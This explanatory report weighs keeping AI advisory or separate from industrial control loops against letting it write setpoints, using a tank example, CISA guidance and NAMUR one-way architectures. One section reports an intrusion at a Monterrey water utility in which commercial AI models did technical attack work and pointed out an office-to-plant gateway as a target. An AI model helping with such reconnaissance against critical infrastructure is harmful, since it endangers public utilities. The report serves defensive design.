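# Keeping AI separate from direct control in older industrial infrastructure, or integrating it tightly

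## How industrial plants are controlled and where AI can be attached

Industrial control systems are the instruments, computers and software that keep refineries, power stations, water works and factories running within their intended limits. Along with building and transport controls, they are a kind of operational technology (OT), which is hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment and processes. Much of this equipment went into service before anyone planned to connect machine learning to it. Owners now have to decide whether AI should only read plant data and advise the staff, also change the targets that conventional controllers work to, or move valves and motors itself. The arguments over these options depend on how a plant's controls fit together, and a single tank can illustrate most of that.

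### One loop, from sensor to valve

In a chemical plant, for example, a pump fills a tank through a valve, and the process downstream draws liquid from the bottom at a rate that varies through the day. The operators want to hold the level at 3.0 metres. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the parts of the *control loop* that does this in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares it with the *setpoint*, the target of 3.0 metres, and computes a new value for the *manipulated variable*, here the opening of the inlet valve. An actuator moves the valve, the level responds, and the cycle repeats.

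The usual rule for the computation is PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

u = u₀ + Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here u is the valve opening, u₀ its normal position, and e the error, meaning the setpoint minus the measured level. Suppose Kp is 50 percentage points of valve opening per metre, and the draw from the tank rises so far that the valve must open 10 points wider to keep up. With the proportional term alone, the level would settle at 2.8 metres, because it takes a constant error of 0.2 metres to hold the valve 10 points wider. The integral term adds up the error over time and keeps opening the valve until the level returns to the setpoint of 3.0 metres. The derivative term responds to the speed of change and damps the swings. An engineer picks the three constants, with no training involved, and can work out on paper what the valve will do for any sequence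 of readings.

The machine that runs the rule is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives actuators in a fixed rhythm called the scan cycle. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), a paper on proving PLC programs correct, describes how the PLC first copies all its inputs into memory at once, so that the program works from a single set of readings. It then runs the program and copies the results to the outputs. A cycle typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds. If it takes too long, a watchdog timer puts the PLC into a fault mode, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of PLC security. Because the cycle is regular, verification software can treat the program as one function applied once per cycle, and can prove for every future cycle that, say, the inlet valve never opens while a high-level switch is on. The fixed timing also means that an AI model on a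 remote server cannot run inside the cycle, because its answer may take 20 milliseconds or two seconds.

Larger sites use a distributed control system (DCS), in which a central supervisory controller sends setpoints to many local controllers and collects data from them. Pipelines, grids and water networks, which spread over long distances, use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). In NIST's example, a SCADA control centre polls its remote sites every 5 or 60 seconds and sends new setpoints when needed, while a PLC or similar unit at each site runs the fast loop.

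Loops can also be nested. The tank's level controller may give a flow target to a second, faster loop that moves the valve. Slower layers sit above both. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes an optimiser at the top that makes economic decisions about setpoints every few hours or days, and a PID layer at the bottom that acts within seconds. Between them is often model predictive control (MPC). An MPC program for the tank would use a mathematical model to predict the level over the next hour for different sequences of inlet flow, then pick the cheapest sequence that keeps the level between, say, 2.0 and 3.5 metres. It passes only the first move down to the PID layer, then solves the problem again with fresh measurements. Machine learning can replace either of the upper layers. A plant that already runs them has a place for an AI that writes setpoints,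 because its engineers already let software do so.

The operators watch all this on a screen called the human-machine interface (HMI), which displays levels, trends and alarms. They can also use it to change a setpoint, retune a controller, or switch the loop to manual and enter the valve opening themselves.

### What stops the tank from overflowing

The tank has four layers of protection, which act in a fixed order. The first is basic control, in which the PID loop closes the inlet valve as the level rises. If the level still reaches 3.4 metres, an alarm sounds and an operator steps in. At 3.7 metres, a *safety instrumented system* (SIS) stops the pump. NIST describes an SIS as a set of safety functions, each with its own sensors, logic and actuators, that brings the process to a safe state once it crosses a preset limit. The last layer is mechanical relief, which needs no software or electricity.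 On this tank it is an overflow pipe to a containment basin, and on a pressurised vessel it would be a spring-loaded valve.

The order matters most when the first layer causes the problem. Suppose the level sensor sticks at 2.9 metres. The controller computes a small error that never goes away, so the integral term opens the inlet valve a little further every cycle while the tank fills. An alarm that uses the same sensor does not sound. The operator may or may not notice that the inflow and outflow no longer add up. The SIS still stops the pump because it has a separate level switch and shares nothing with the failed loop.

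Designers used to enforce that independence by keeping the SIS off every other network. NIST notes that some modern plants instead use integrated control and safety systems, in which the two systems communicate and may be sold as one device by a single vendor. The safety part must still comply with IEC 61511, the international standard for an SIS. NIST finds SISs typically in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes. In plants without one, the last electrical protection may be a simple *interlock*, fixed logic or wiring that blocks an action under a stated condition.

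If an AI makes an error in basic control, up to three other layers can therefore still catch it. But if the same AI sets the target level and decides which alarms reach the operator, it is part of two of the four layers, and a single fault can make both fail.

### The Purdue levels

Engineers also sort a plant's equipment by its distance from the physical process, using the Purdue model, named after the university where it originated. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, used the model to show where AI can be used in a plant. The table summarizes the examples in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

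| Level | Equipment | Example AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training predictive models or spotting significant deviations |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | On some modern devices, small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and maintaining a known safe state |
| 2, local supervisory | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
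| 3, site-wide supervisory | Production management systems, historians (databases of past readings) | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, enterprise | Business IT | Workflow optimisation, including with AI agents and large language models; analysis of plant and business data for performance and security threats |

The agencies place predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where the language models may work on data exported from the plant. The table mixes established uses with potential ones, so it doesn't show which are in place today. In nearly every entry, AI reads data and gives advice. The exception is level 1, where load balancing and maintaining a safe state suggest some action on equipment. No entry has a model choosing setpoints. Elsewhere in the document, the agencies discuss "active" AI that influences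 control directly, and they urge caution with it. Official guidance on this subject is still new. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed new or expanded material on AI for the next edition of the institute's own guide.

A Purdue level describes where software runs but not what it is allowed to do. A model on a level 3 server might forecast bearing wear, or it might write setpoints to every control loop on the site.

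### What "legacy" means

Legacy plants are usually still operating, and often cannot easily be stopped. NIST puts the lifetime of OT components at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office computing. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, describes lifetimes of decades and warns that older components may no longer have security support.

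The equipment is also closed. A PLC maker sells its programming software and controller as a matched pair, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*, blame this arrangement for vendor lock-in and poor compatibility between makes. According to NIST, an owner who installs third-party software without the vendor's approval can lose the vendor's support. The processors have little spare memory or computing power because their designers sized both for the original task, and adding more may be impossible. Owners also have few opportunities to make changes. They often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and restarting a component to test a change, which is routine in an office, may disturb production.

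Lack of authentication is the trait that matters most for AI. In February 2026, CISA found that many owners still use industrial protocols without basic authentication or integrity checks, although secure versions have existed for more than two decades, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on US government technology. On such a network, a PLC will act on any correctly formed write command, whether it came from the operator's screen, an AI server or an intruder. The PLC's program can limit every level setpoint to between 2.5 and 3.2 metres, but it can't reliably apply one range to the AI and a wider one to the operator.

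### How closely AI can be coupled to the process

The word AI needs narrowing first. Under the broad definition in the 2025 guidance even ladder logic, a common way of programming PLCs, counts as AI, and so do some safety instrumented systems. The agencies themselves concentrate on machine learning, language models and AI agents. The dispute is about *learned components*, software whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation. A learned component can attach to the tank in five ways, from loosest to tightest:

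1. *Offline analysis.* A copy of the plant's data goes to a model elsewhere. An engineer might learn from it that the inlet valve sticks below 20% opening.
2. *Advisory AI.* The model reads live data and recommends, for instance, a target of 2.7 metres before the afternoon peak. A person makes every change.
3. *Supervisory AI.* The model writes the setpoint and the PID loop carries it out. The valve still follows a rule that an engineer can check, toward a target that the model chose.
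4. *Direct AI control.* The model takes the place of the PID rule and writes the valve opening itself.
5. *AI inside a safety function.* The model decides, or helps to decide, whether the pump must stop. An error in direct control can create a *demand*, an event that requires the safety function to act. An error here can leave the demand unmet.

The agencies' division between passive and active AI falls between the second and third steps, where a person stops making each change. Timing requirements also become stricter along the scale. A recommendation that arrives a minute late may do no harm, but a controller in the fast loop must produce an output every cycle. CISA and its partners note that timing requirements differ greatly between sectors and matter more when the AI actively takes part in control.

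The arrangement that Liu and colleagues call "AI-in-the-loop" fits the scale badly. In it, a model, such as one for visual inspection, feeds its results into an ordinary control program. If a camera and a neural network replaced the tank's level sensor, the network would write neither a setpoint nor a valve position, but the PID rule would move the valve based on whatever level the network reported. A wrong reading could then cause the same problem as the stuck sensor, so for judging risk, this arrangement belongs close to direct control.

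AI that writes control programs falls outside the scale, because it does its work before the program runs. Liu and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek V4, generate a program for a sorting line from a written description and install it on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. In a second test, the model revised the program so that a camera could tell several product types apart. Nobody intervened after the prompt. They stress that fixed logic still controls the actuators, and they describe the AI's role as that of an architect. The demonstration used three coloured lights in place of the conveyor motor, the sensor and the robot arm, so no physical process could go wrong.

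The claim about fixed logic is true but less reassuring than it seems, because a PLC repeats wrong instructions as reliably as correct ones. *PLC-BinX* (2026), a paper on analysing compiled PLC programs, points out that even a small change in the logic may directly alter the physical process. Using AI to generate the code does give engineers time to simulate the program, read it, or check it with a prover before it operates a valve. Liu and colleagues list correctness and real-time reliability among the unsolved problems and suggest formal verification as one remedy. Engineers have less time for these checks if the AI rewrites the program while the plant runs. The 2025 guidance treats this case as active AI and asks for points where a person can intervene.

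### Three kinds of separation

An owner who promises to keep AI separate may mean any of three things. *Functional separation* limits what the AI may command. *Network separation* limits which machines it can reach. *Physical separation* limits the hardware it shares with the controls, such as processors, power supplies and sensors. A plant can have one of these without the others.

Functional separation can be incomplete even when an advisory model's program only produces recommendations. If the model runs on a level 3 site server that reads the tank level over a network connection to the PLC, an unauthenticated protocol will carry write commands over that connection as easily as read requests. Anyone who takes over the server can then move the valve. Running the model on its own hardware does not prevent this.

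Suppose a learned controller sits in a cabinet beside the tank, has no connection to any outside network, and sets the valve opening. An attacker in the company's office network cannot reach it, but the controller still has full command of the valve.

A small anomaly detector can also run on the PLC itself, as the level 1 row of the table allows. Even if it can't write outputs, it uses computing time that the PID rule needs, unless the manufacturer has given it a separate processor. If it makes the scan run too long, the watchdog puts the whole PLC into fault mode and the loop stops, whether or not the detector was right.

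Some devices enforce more than one kind of separation. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between adjacent levels, so that a level 4 machine cannot contact levels 2, 1 or 0 directly. A unidirectional gateway is stricter because it lets data pass in only one direction. If it sends data outward from level 2, a model at level 3 or above has no network path for sending commands back, so it can only be advisory, whatever its programmers intended. A firewall that allows setpoint writes gives a weaker guarantee, because a rule that checks only which machines may connect would not block a mistaken target of 30 metres instead of 3.0.

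Older plants often already have a physical barrier, the key switch on the front of the controller. NIST advises leaving the keys of PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position except during programming. On many brands of controller, that position blocks new control programs, whether a person or an AI wrote them. The key does not block setpoint changes, which are part of normal operation.

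## The case for keeping AI out of the control loop

This policy allows offline analysis and advisory AI, and nothing tighter. The case for it has four premises:

1. Nobody can list in advance all the ways a learned component may fail.
2. Its accuracy drifts as the plant changes.
3. A connection that lets it write to the controls is also a path for attackers.
4. Most of the value of AI in a plant comes from advice.

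The case for keeping AI out of the control loop rests on the risks of failure, drift and attack when AI can act, and on the premise that an owner gives up little by not letting it. Someone can accept that all the risks are real and still reject the policy if automatic action earns enough to outweigh them.

### Failures that nobody can list

Engineers analyse a plant's hazards by working out how each part can fail. The tank's level sensor can stick, read high or lose its signal, and the inlet valve can jam open or shut. They then work out how each failure affects the level and which layer of protection catches it. The PID rule fits this method too, because its output is predictable.

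When a neural network sets a valve, its output depends on thousands or millions of numbers adjusted during training. Engineers can test as many combinations of readings as they have time for, but the tests don't tell them what the network will do with a combination they haven't tested. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies write that adding AI to an operational technology (OT) network inevitably creates new failure states, and that it is vital for owners to understand when a model gives unreliable results. Some techniques try to explain a model's individual outputs, but the agencies call it an open question whether these are adequate for OT.

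An engineer who favours direct control could reply that she doesn't need the list of possible mistakes, because the network's only output is a valve opening between 0 and 100%. She can assume that the controller may send any opening at any moment, and check that the tank still doesn't overflow. It doesn't, because the separate level switch stops the pump at 3.7 metres no matter what opened the valve. She might add that nobody can list all the mistakes of a human operator either, yet plants still let operators move valves.

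A level switch that stops the pump is a good safeguard for a single tank, but this approach gets weaker as the controller's outputs multiply. A learned controller running a distillation column might set ten valves. Even with only ten positions each, the valves would have ten billion combinations, before counting the order and timing of the moves. Some combinations can damage equipment even though every valve stays within its own limits. Full heating is harmless at normal flow but may ruin a heater when the flow is close to zero. Preventing overflows is also not enough to make a controller useful. Each time the level switch stops the pump, the downstream process may lose its supply, and a controller that causes this twice a week is useless even if nothing spills.

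The comparison with operators is partly fair. An operator can make a mistake nobody foresaw, but she usually changes one or two things, waits for the effect, and can explain afterwards what she was trying to do. So the premise is strong for processes with many interacting variables, and rather weak for a tank with one valve and an independent switch.

### Models that go out of date

As valves wear, heat exchangers foul and catalysts age, a model trained on a plant's past data loses accuracy. CISA lists this problem, called model drift, among the main risks of AI in OT. Deliberate changes to the plant have the same effect. Suppose the owner of the tank installs a larger pump, so that a 40% valve opening lets in 13 cubic metres an hour instead of 10. A model that learned the old relation will keep opening the valve too far.

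Defenders of AI control point out that conventional controllers have this problem too. An engineer tuned the PID constants for the old pump, and somebody has to refit the model in an MPC program from time to time. The owner can also retrain a learned model, perhaps for less than a consultant would charge to retune twenty loops.

But engineers understand how a PID loop degrades. With the larger pump, each movement of the valve has 30% more effect, so the level may swing more. As long as the loop stays stable, the integral term still brings the level back to the setpoint. A learned controller also receives the level reading, but it isn't guaranteed to remove the error unless its designers build in something similar. Retraining can restore the controller's accuracy, but it also changes its behaviour, so the tests that engineers ran on the old version no longer cover it.

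Advisory models drift as much as models in the control loop, but a plant can tolerate their drift more easily. CISA and its partners want owners to set thresholds at which a plant reverts from AI to its older systems. With an advisory model, operators can do this by ignoring its output. In the guidance's worked example, a maintenance model has read-only access, a separate statistical check flags any prediction outside the usual range, and a log records every input and output.

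Bad advice still causes problems, and the agencies tell owners to compare a model's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks 1,000 machines a day, one of which has a real fault. If the model catches that fault and wrongly flags only 1% of the healthy machines, staff get about eleven alarms, ten of them false. Each false alarm leads to an unnecessary inspection, and some may lead to an unnecessary shutdown.

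### What the nine agencies advise

The December 2025 guidance comes close to making this policy official. CISA and its partners recommend that owners do the following:

- Push the data that AI needs out of the OT network, without giving the AI system persistent access into it. If the data has to go on to business networks, send it one way, through staging buffers (intermediate stores) that someone audits.
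- Limit AI's active control of OT "without a human in the loop", because of safety concerns and because AI systems may respond too slowly.
- Provide a failsafe that returns any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual operation.
- Keep large language models away from safety decisions. These models "almost certainly should not" make them, since they can produce plausible but false information.
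- Check first whether an established technology would do the job.

This guidance leans toward separation, but the agencies ask owners to limit active control rather than rule it out. Their level 1 examples include small models on PLCs. Their warning about language models covers safety decisions, so an owner who wants one to choose an economic setpoint has to rely on the more general advice. The agencies also state in a disclaimer that the document imposes no requirements and overrides no existing law.

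The agencies urge caution mainly because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them when AI influences control directly. This is plausible, but the agencies support it with reasoning about risk and offer no trials or accident records. Human approval also has limits. If a process can go wrong in two seconds, a person who must approve each action will be too late to help, so the owner has to choose between conventional automation and AI that acts alone.

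### Getting data out of the plant

An owner can build the outward path from standard parts. The tank's PLC sends the level to a historian inside the OT network. The historian might store one reading per second, and a program beside it copies each new reading and sends it through a *data diode*, a hardware-only unidirectional gateway with a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other. A second database collects the copies in a buffer zone, also called a demilitarised zone, which is a small network that separates the plant from the office. This *replicated historian* holds the same readings as the original, a few seconds late.

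The AI model and everyone in the company who wants plant data read only the replica. A badly written query that runs for an hour slows the replica but not the original. An intruder who takes over the replica can still falsify the data that the model and the office receive.

The diode complicates data transfer because most network software requires the receiver to confirm what has arrived, and a diode makes confirmation impossible. Programs on both sides have to work around this, for example by sending each reading twice and numbering the readings so that the receiver can detect a gap. Pushing data out through an ordinary firewall avoids this problem but gives a weaker guarantee, because replies still come in over the connection even though only the plant can open it. Collecting the data also uses network capacity, and in a fictional business case for a generator, CISA and its partners cap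 the traffic at 80% of the available bandwidth.

The process industries have a more detailed version of this design. NAMUR, an association of companies in those industries that use automation technology, published the NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA) in a recommendation called NE 175. *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) explains that the four levels of a traditional plant, from field devices up to production management, depend so closely on one another that a new technology may require changes at every level. NOA therefore leaves the existing structure unchanged and adds a side channel next to it. genua, a company that sells data diodes, says this one-way channel is suitable for existing plants with life cycles of 30 years or more.

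The architecture has three domains. Core process control contains the controllers and everything they need to run the plant. Plant-specific monitoring and optimisation is the buffer zone, and belongs to the plant owner, who decides what enters and leaves. Outside software, including AI, runs in central monitoring and optimisation, and NE 175 allows it only to read data.

A further recommendation, NE 177, covers the gateway between the control system and other systems. According to PROCESS Worldwide's *New Namur Recommendation*, it requires data to flow in one direction without feedback and defines two protection profiles, Basic and Extended, for different security levels. CPP's *Implementation of the NOA concept* calls the one-way element a "symbolic data diode". An owner should ask the supplier whether hardware or software enforces the one-way flow, because a configuration error can defeat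 software but can't make hardware send data back if it has no transmitter for the return path.

### Sending a request back

NAMUR also provides for traffic in the other direction. In its *verification of request* procedure, NE 178, outside software may ask for a change to the plant but can't make the change itself. Pakala and Diedrich worked from a draft, in which a request goes through these steps:

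1. *Authentication and authorisation.* The software proves its identity to a verification server, which then checks for each request whether this sender may make it.
2. *Verification.* The server tests the request against true-or-false rules that the plant owner has written.
3. *Mapping.* The sender doesn't know how the plant works inside, so it might simply ask for the water supply to stop. A server translates this into a change to one particular valve.
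4. *Acceptance.* The server checks that the plant is in a suitable state. It may refuse, for example, if the staff who have to watch the change are absent.
5. *Mapping verification.* The server checks that the change is still relevant. If the request affects several devices and one of the changes is impossible, it rejects them all.

The servers record and timestamp every step. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*, a notice of the final version, lists the same steps and adds that the sender receives the status of its request but no information about the plant's internal systems.

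Pakala and Diedrich built a prototype for a water tank much like the one in this report's example. The sender can request only that the inlet valve be opened or closed. Because the water source might stay closed for good, the prototype closes the valve only if the water level is above the midpoint between the tank's lower and upper limits. With limits of 2.0 and 3.5 metres, the midpoint is 2.75 metres, so the server would carry out a request to close the valve at 2.9 metres and reject it at 2.6.

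Most of the protection here comes from the short list of requests. An attacker who took over the outside software could open or close one valve, and could close it only when the tank had a reserve. But the rules don't check whether a permitted request is sensible. At 2.9 metres, the server would cut off the water on request, whether or not there was a good reason to.

The security agencies want a human in the loop, but the draft of NAMUR's NE 178, as Pakala and Diedrich report it, calls for efforts to automate the acceptance step and avoid human interference. If an owner follows that advice, the system is no longer advisory, because a model's request can reach the valve without anyone looking at it. An owner who wants to keep AI out of the loop can install the one-way channel without the NE 178 procedure, or use the procedure with a person at the acceptance step.

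### The intrusion near Monterrey

This engineering makes sense only if attackers look for connections between office networks and plant controls. A recent case in Mexico is a partial test of whether they do. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder compromised several Mexican government organisations, including a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area. The security firm Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's materials and asked Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, to help with the part about the utility.

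According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the intruder got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work. The intruder had shown no earlier interest in OT. While surveying the network, Claude identified a server linking the office to the industrial systems as a valuable target, although nobody had given the model any background on industrial control. Attempts to get into the server failed, and Dragos found no further evidence of an OT breach. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports the same outcome.

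The server was the kind of machine the security premise warns about, because people on the office network could reach it and it offered both monitoring and control of industrial equipment. With a one-way link in its place, an intruder might have found a copy of the plant's data but no controls. The case also suggests that such machines are becoming more dangerous. Dragos found that the models contributed no new techniques against industrial systems, but it thinks they reduce the skill and time an attacker needs. Older plants have been partly protected because few outsiders understand their equipment, and this protection weakens if a commercial model can supply the knowledge.

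The incident is weaker evidence about whether a plant should use AI itself. Dragos describes the server as an industrial gateway and management platform, and gives no sign that it ran a learned component. A utility could ban AI from its control loops and still own such a server. If it does, an AI system that writes setpoints through the same gateway adds less exposure than it would in a plant with no inward path. The access control on this two-way connection also stopped the intruder at the login, so nobody knows what would have happened past that point.

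The best objection to the security premise is that write access can be limited. In the April 2026 guide to zero trust, a security approach that grants no device or user automatic trust, CISA and other US departments and agencies recommend separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. On the tank, a model could then have permission to write only the level setpoint. An attacker who took over the model would control only that setpoint, and the PLC could limit its range.

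This objection is strong for new equipment, but the lack of authentication on old equipment undermines it. The guide acknowledges that many OT systems predate modern identity management and need compensating controls above the device level. In practice, that means putting a filter in front of the PLC, and somebody has to maintain and defend that filter too. The guide still describes OT traffic as mainly one-way, with plants pushing data out and keeping inbound connections to a minimum. It lists data diodes as one way to do this and advises owners to separate control systems from safety systems.

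The same paper warns that segmentation, the division of a network into isolated parts, "alone is not foolproof", because staff can bridge an air gap or set a firewall rule too loosely. It advises against buying equipment whose security depends on isolation. Later in 2026, the US National Security Agency gave similar advice in an information sheet, mainly for national security and defence systems. According to ExecutiveGov, the sheet tells owners to assume that intruders may already be inside and warns that adding AI to OT creates new points of attack. Dragos likewise considers firewalls and segmentation necessary but increasingly insufficient without monitoring inside the plant. Dragos sells such monitoring, but the government guidance also advises against relying on separation alone.

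### What a one-way link leaves open

Advice is useful only if it gets back into the plant, and the person who enters it can carry a mistake past the diode. Suppose the tank's level sensor starts to read 0.3 metres low. The wrong readings pass out through the diode to the model, which recommends raising the target from 3.0 to 3.2 metres to build up a reserve before the afternoon peak. The operator agrees and enters the new target, which is within the PLC's permitted range of 2.5 to 3.2 metres. The PID loop fills the tank until the sensor reads 3.2, when the real level is 3.5. As with the stuck sensor, the alarm stays silent, and only 0.2 metres remain before the separate switch stops the pump.

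No attacker was involved, and every device worked as designed. An intruder who falsified readings in the replica could also steer the AI's recommendations. The PLC's limits would still contain the damage, which is a reason to keep them tight even when the AI has no write access. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own observations. That works only while operators keep checking, and they may stop after months of good advice.

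Operators also need a screen to see the model's advice. The agencies would ideally have staff monitor an AI system on the existing operator displays, so that everything is in one place. If those displays are inside the OT network and the model is outside, the information has to travel inward, which the diode prevents. The owner can instead put a second screen in the control room and connect it only to the office network, which is less convenient but keeps the link one-way. Running the model inside the plant avoids the second screen, but then someone has to bring in every new version, perhaps on a memory stick. In the zero-trust guide, CISA and its co-authors call removable media a significant route of attack on isolated systems.

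Sending data out of the plant also creates a risk. CISA and its partners note that an attacker can use a central store of plant data to plan more targeted damage. Network and logic diagrams stay useful to an attacker for years. Pressure and flow readings lose their value sooner, but a model trained on them may retain traces of them. A diode does not reduce this risk, so the owner has to limit what data leaves. The agencies suggest sending out only the summaries that the model needs, which is better than copying the whole historian.

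Finally, AI can enter a plant as part of new equipment. The agencies report that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. An owner who buys one to replace a worn-out controller could create the inward path that the diode was meant to prevent. The agencies advise asking vendors whether a device can run without continuous internet access, and insisting on being able to turn off its AI features.

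### How much advice is worth

Keeping AI out of the control loop is an easy choice if its advice alone provides most of the benefit, which is plausible for maintenance. In the agencies' fictional case, a model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the owner hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. With a month's warning, nothing is lost if a person reads the prediction an hour late. It is harder to judge whether advice is enough for running a process, because conditions may change faster than people can respond.

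One of the few published figures comes from Evonik Oxeno, a German company that makes chemicals from four-carbon (C4) hydrocarbons. The trade magazine Chemical Processing reports that the company uses AI-based models at its sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. One application is a steam-heated distillation process that separates 1-butene from a mixed feed. More steam generally gives a purer product. Off-specification product costs more than wasted steam, so operators who don't know exactly how much steam a feed needs have reason to use too much.

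An ordinary process simulation can find the right operating conditions but may take too long to help during a shift. Evonik's engineers therefore ran more than 1 million simulations in advance and used the results to build fast "gray-box" models, which combine machine learning with equations for thermodynamics and reaction rates. Within seconds, these models recommend conditions intended to minimize energy use while still meeting the product specification. Operators review the recommendations on a dashboard before changing anything.

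In an October 2026 paper in *Chemical Engineering & Technology*, Evonik's researchers reported that daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after the company introduced the dashboard in late 2024. The product stayed within its specified limits, so the savings did not come from accepting a less pure product.

This is a before-and-after comparison of one process, so anything else that changed around the same time could account for part of the fall. Output is the most obvious candidate, because the figure is for steam per day. A column that uses 200 tonnes of steam a day to make 100 tonnes of product would show the same 6% fall if production dropped to 94 tonnes and steam use to 188, with no gain in efficiency. Weather affects heat losses, and the composition of the feed also varies, which is why the company wanted the models. Operators may also have used less steam because a new screen drew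 their attention to it, in which case a plain display of steam use might have worked nearly as well. Chemical Processing mentions no comparison group and no correction for any of these factors, and describes the saving only as "associated with" the dashboard.

The company also has an interest in a good result. Ridder (2026), in *Evonik-CFO rechnet mit Verkauf der C4-Chemie im ersten Quartal*, reports that Evonik has long wanted to sell the C4 business and that its finance chief expects to have something to announce in the first quarter. The figure may still be right, since a saving of a few percent is believable for a process that operators previously ran with a safety margin. A stronger test would switch the dashboard on and off in alternate weeks and compare steam per tonne for similar feeds.

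Even if the models account for the whole 6% saving, advice may not capture most of the value, because that depends on how much automatic control would save on the same column. Advice captures six-sevenths of the benefit if automatic control would save 7%, but two-fifths if it would save 15%. The share probably depends on how quickly the feed changes. An operator who adjusts the column every four hours can follow a feed that changes once a day, but will miss most of the savings if it changes every twenty minutes.

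Companies may treat advisory models as a step toward automatic control. Evonik is developing a way to send its models' results to its control systems automatically. At another plant, in Singapore, it is testing software from Imubit, a US firm, that estimates catalyst life and compares operating options. GlobeNewswire's *Evonik and Imubit launch AI pilot in Singapore* (2026), a company press release, describes the pilot as "open-loop", meaning that operators and engineers receive the results and the software changes nothing. An Imubit executive says in the release that starting this way allows an informed assessment before anyone considers going further. On the 1-butene column, automatic transfer would let Evonik run the same models with and without an operator in between, and so measure the benefit it misses when the models only advise.

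## The case for AI that adjusts targets within fixed limits

An AI system that sends its targets straight to the controls can revise them every few minutes without an operator typing them in. People who favour this supervisory arrangement agree with advocates of separation that nobody can list every mistake a learned component might make, and that its accuracy drifts. But they think the owner can limit the consequences in advance. If the PLC accepts only targets between 2.5 and 3.2 metres, even a bad target is a level at which the operators would be willing to run the tank. A bad target may waste energy or use up the reserve, but the PID loop still keeps the level steady.

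AI that adjusts targets within fixed limits has a precedent in model predictive control (MPC) programs, which have sent setpoints to conventional control loops for decades. According to ABB's product page *800xA APC*, MPC has handled processes with delays and strongly interacting variables in many industrial applications. ABB says connectivity, safety locks and operator screens make MPC hard to adopt.

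A learned optimiser can use the connection that plants built for model predictive control (MPC), but MPC is a weaker precedent for trusting the optimiser's targets. Engineers can usually inspect an MPC program's model term by term, and MPC's long record doesn't show that a neural network will choose good targets.

### How a control system accepts a target from outside

A control loop's mode determines where its setpoint comes from. An operator enters the setpoint in automatic mode, while a host computer supplies it in *remote cascade* mode, as described in Emerson's *FOUNDATION Fieldbus Function Blocks*, a manual for devices on a digital instrument network. The operator has to put the tank's loop into remote cascade mode before the AI can affect anything.

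The AI then proposes a setpoint by writing it to its own memory location. On DeltaV, Emerson's DCS, each mode has a separate location for its setpoint, according to a reply in the user-forum thread *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*. The proposal therefore doesn't overwrite the target the operator entered.

Next, the DCS checks the proposal. The simplest check is whether the setpoint is within range. The PID function in a Rosemount flowmeter, for example, has configurable upper and lower setpoint limits. Rate of change is a less obvious problem. According to *Pr 5350*, a manual for equipment on the same kind of network, control blocks apply their built-in rate limit only in automatic mode, so a loop in remote cascade could jump from 2.5 to 3.2 metres at once unless an engineer adds a separate rate check. The engineer should also test whether the range limits still apply in remote cascade.

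The DCS can check data quality too. *APM Control Functions & Algorithms* (2003) describes a controller in which every input has a status of normal, uncertain or bad, and a sum of several inputs becomes bad if any one of them is bad. Some equipment more than 20 years old can therefore make this check. On the tank, the DCS could refuse new targets while the level reading is bad. This check catches a broken wire more easily than a sensor stuck at a believable 2.9 metres.

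A *watchdog signal* confirms that the AI is still running. It can be a counter that the AI program increases by one after each calculation. DeltaV has a related timer that takes the loop out of remote cascade if the outside software doesn't update the setpoint within a specified time. The counter should come from the optimising program itself, because a separate communication program may keep resending an old target after the optimiser has frozen.

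The loop accepts the target if every check passes, but usually holds the last good target if a check fails or the signal stops. Some devices let engineers choose the response. A valve positioner's *Parameter description* includes a setting for what to do when the link to the host exceeds its monitoring time. Emerson's on/off output blocks can hold their value or move to a preset one when a cascade input goes bad.

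Finally, control has to return to the operator without a sudden valve movement, so the operator's setpoint must start from the value the loop was using. The optimiser also needs that value for its next calculation. The valve positioner reports its target to the host after any ramp, so the optimiser can start from the actual target rather than the one it requested.

### A lost connection on the tank

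Suppose the AI revises the tank's target every few minutes and sends a watchdog signal every 10 seconds. The DCS allows the setpoint to move by up to 0.02 metres a minute and treats the connection as lost after 30 seconds without a signal.

| Time | Event | Setpoint in use |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | The operator enables AI targets. The first one equals the current setpoint, so the valve doesn't move. | 3.00 m |
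| 13:02 | The AI asks for 3.40 m. The DCS rejects it because the limit is 3.20 m. | 3.00 m |
| 13:05 | The AI asks for 3.20 m to build a reserve for the afternoon peak. The DCS accepts and starts a gradual change. | 3.00 m |
| 13:09:00 | The last watchdog signal arrives. | 3.08 m |
| 13:09:30 | The DCS stops the change, sounds an alarm and returns the loop to the operator. | 3.09 m |
| 13:25 | The connection recovers. The DCS ignores the AI until the operator enables it again. | 3.09 m |

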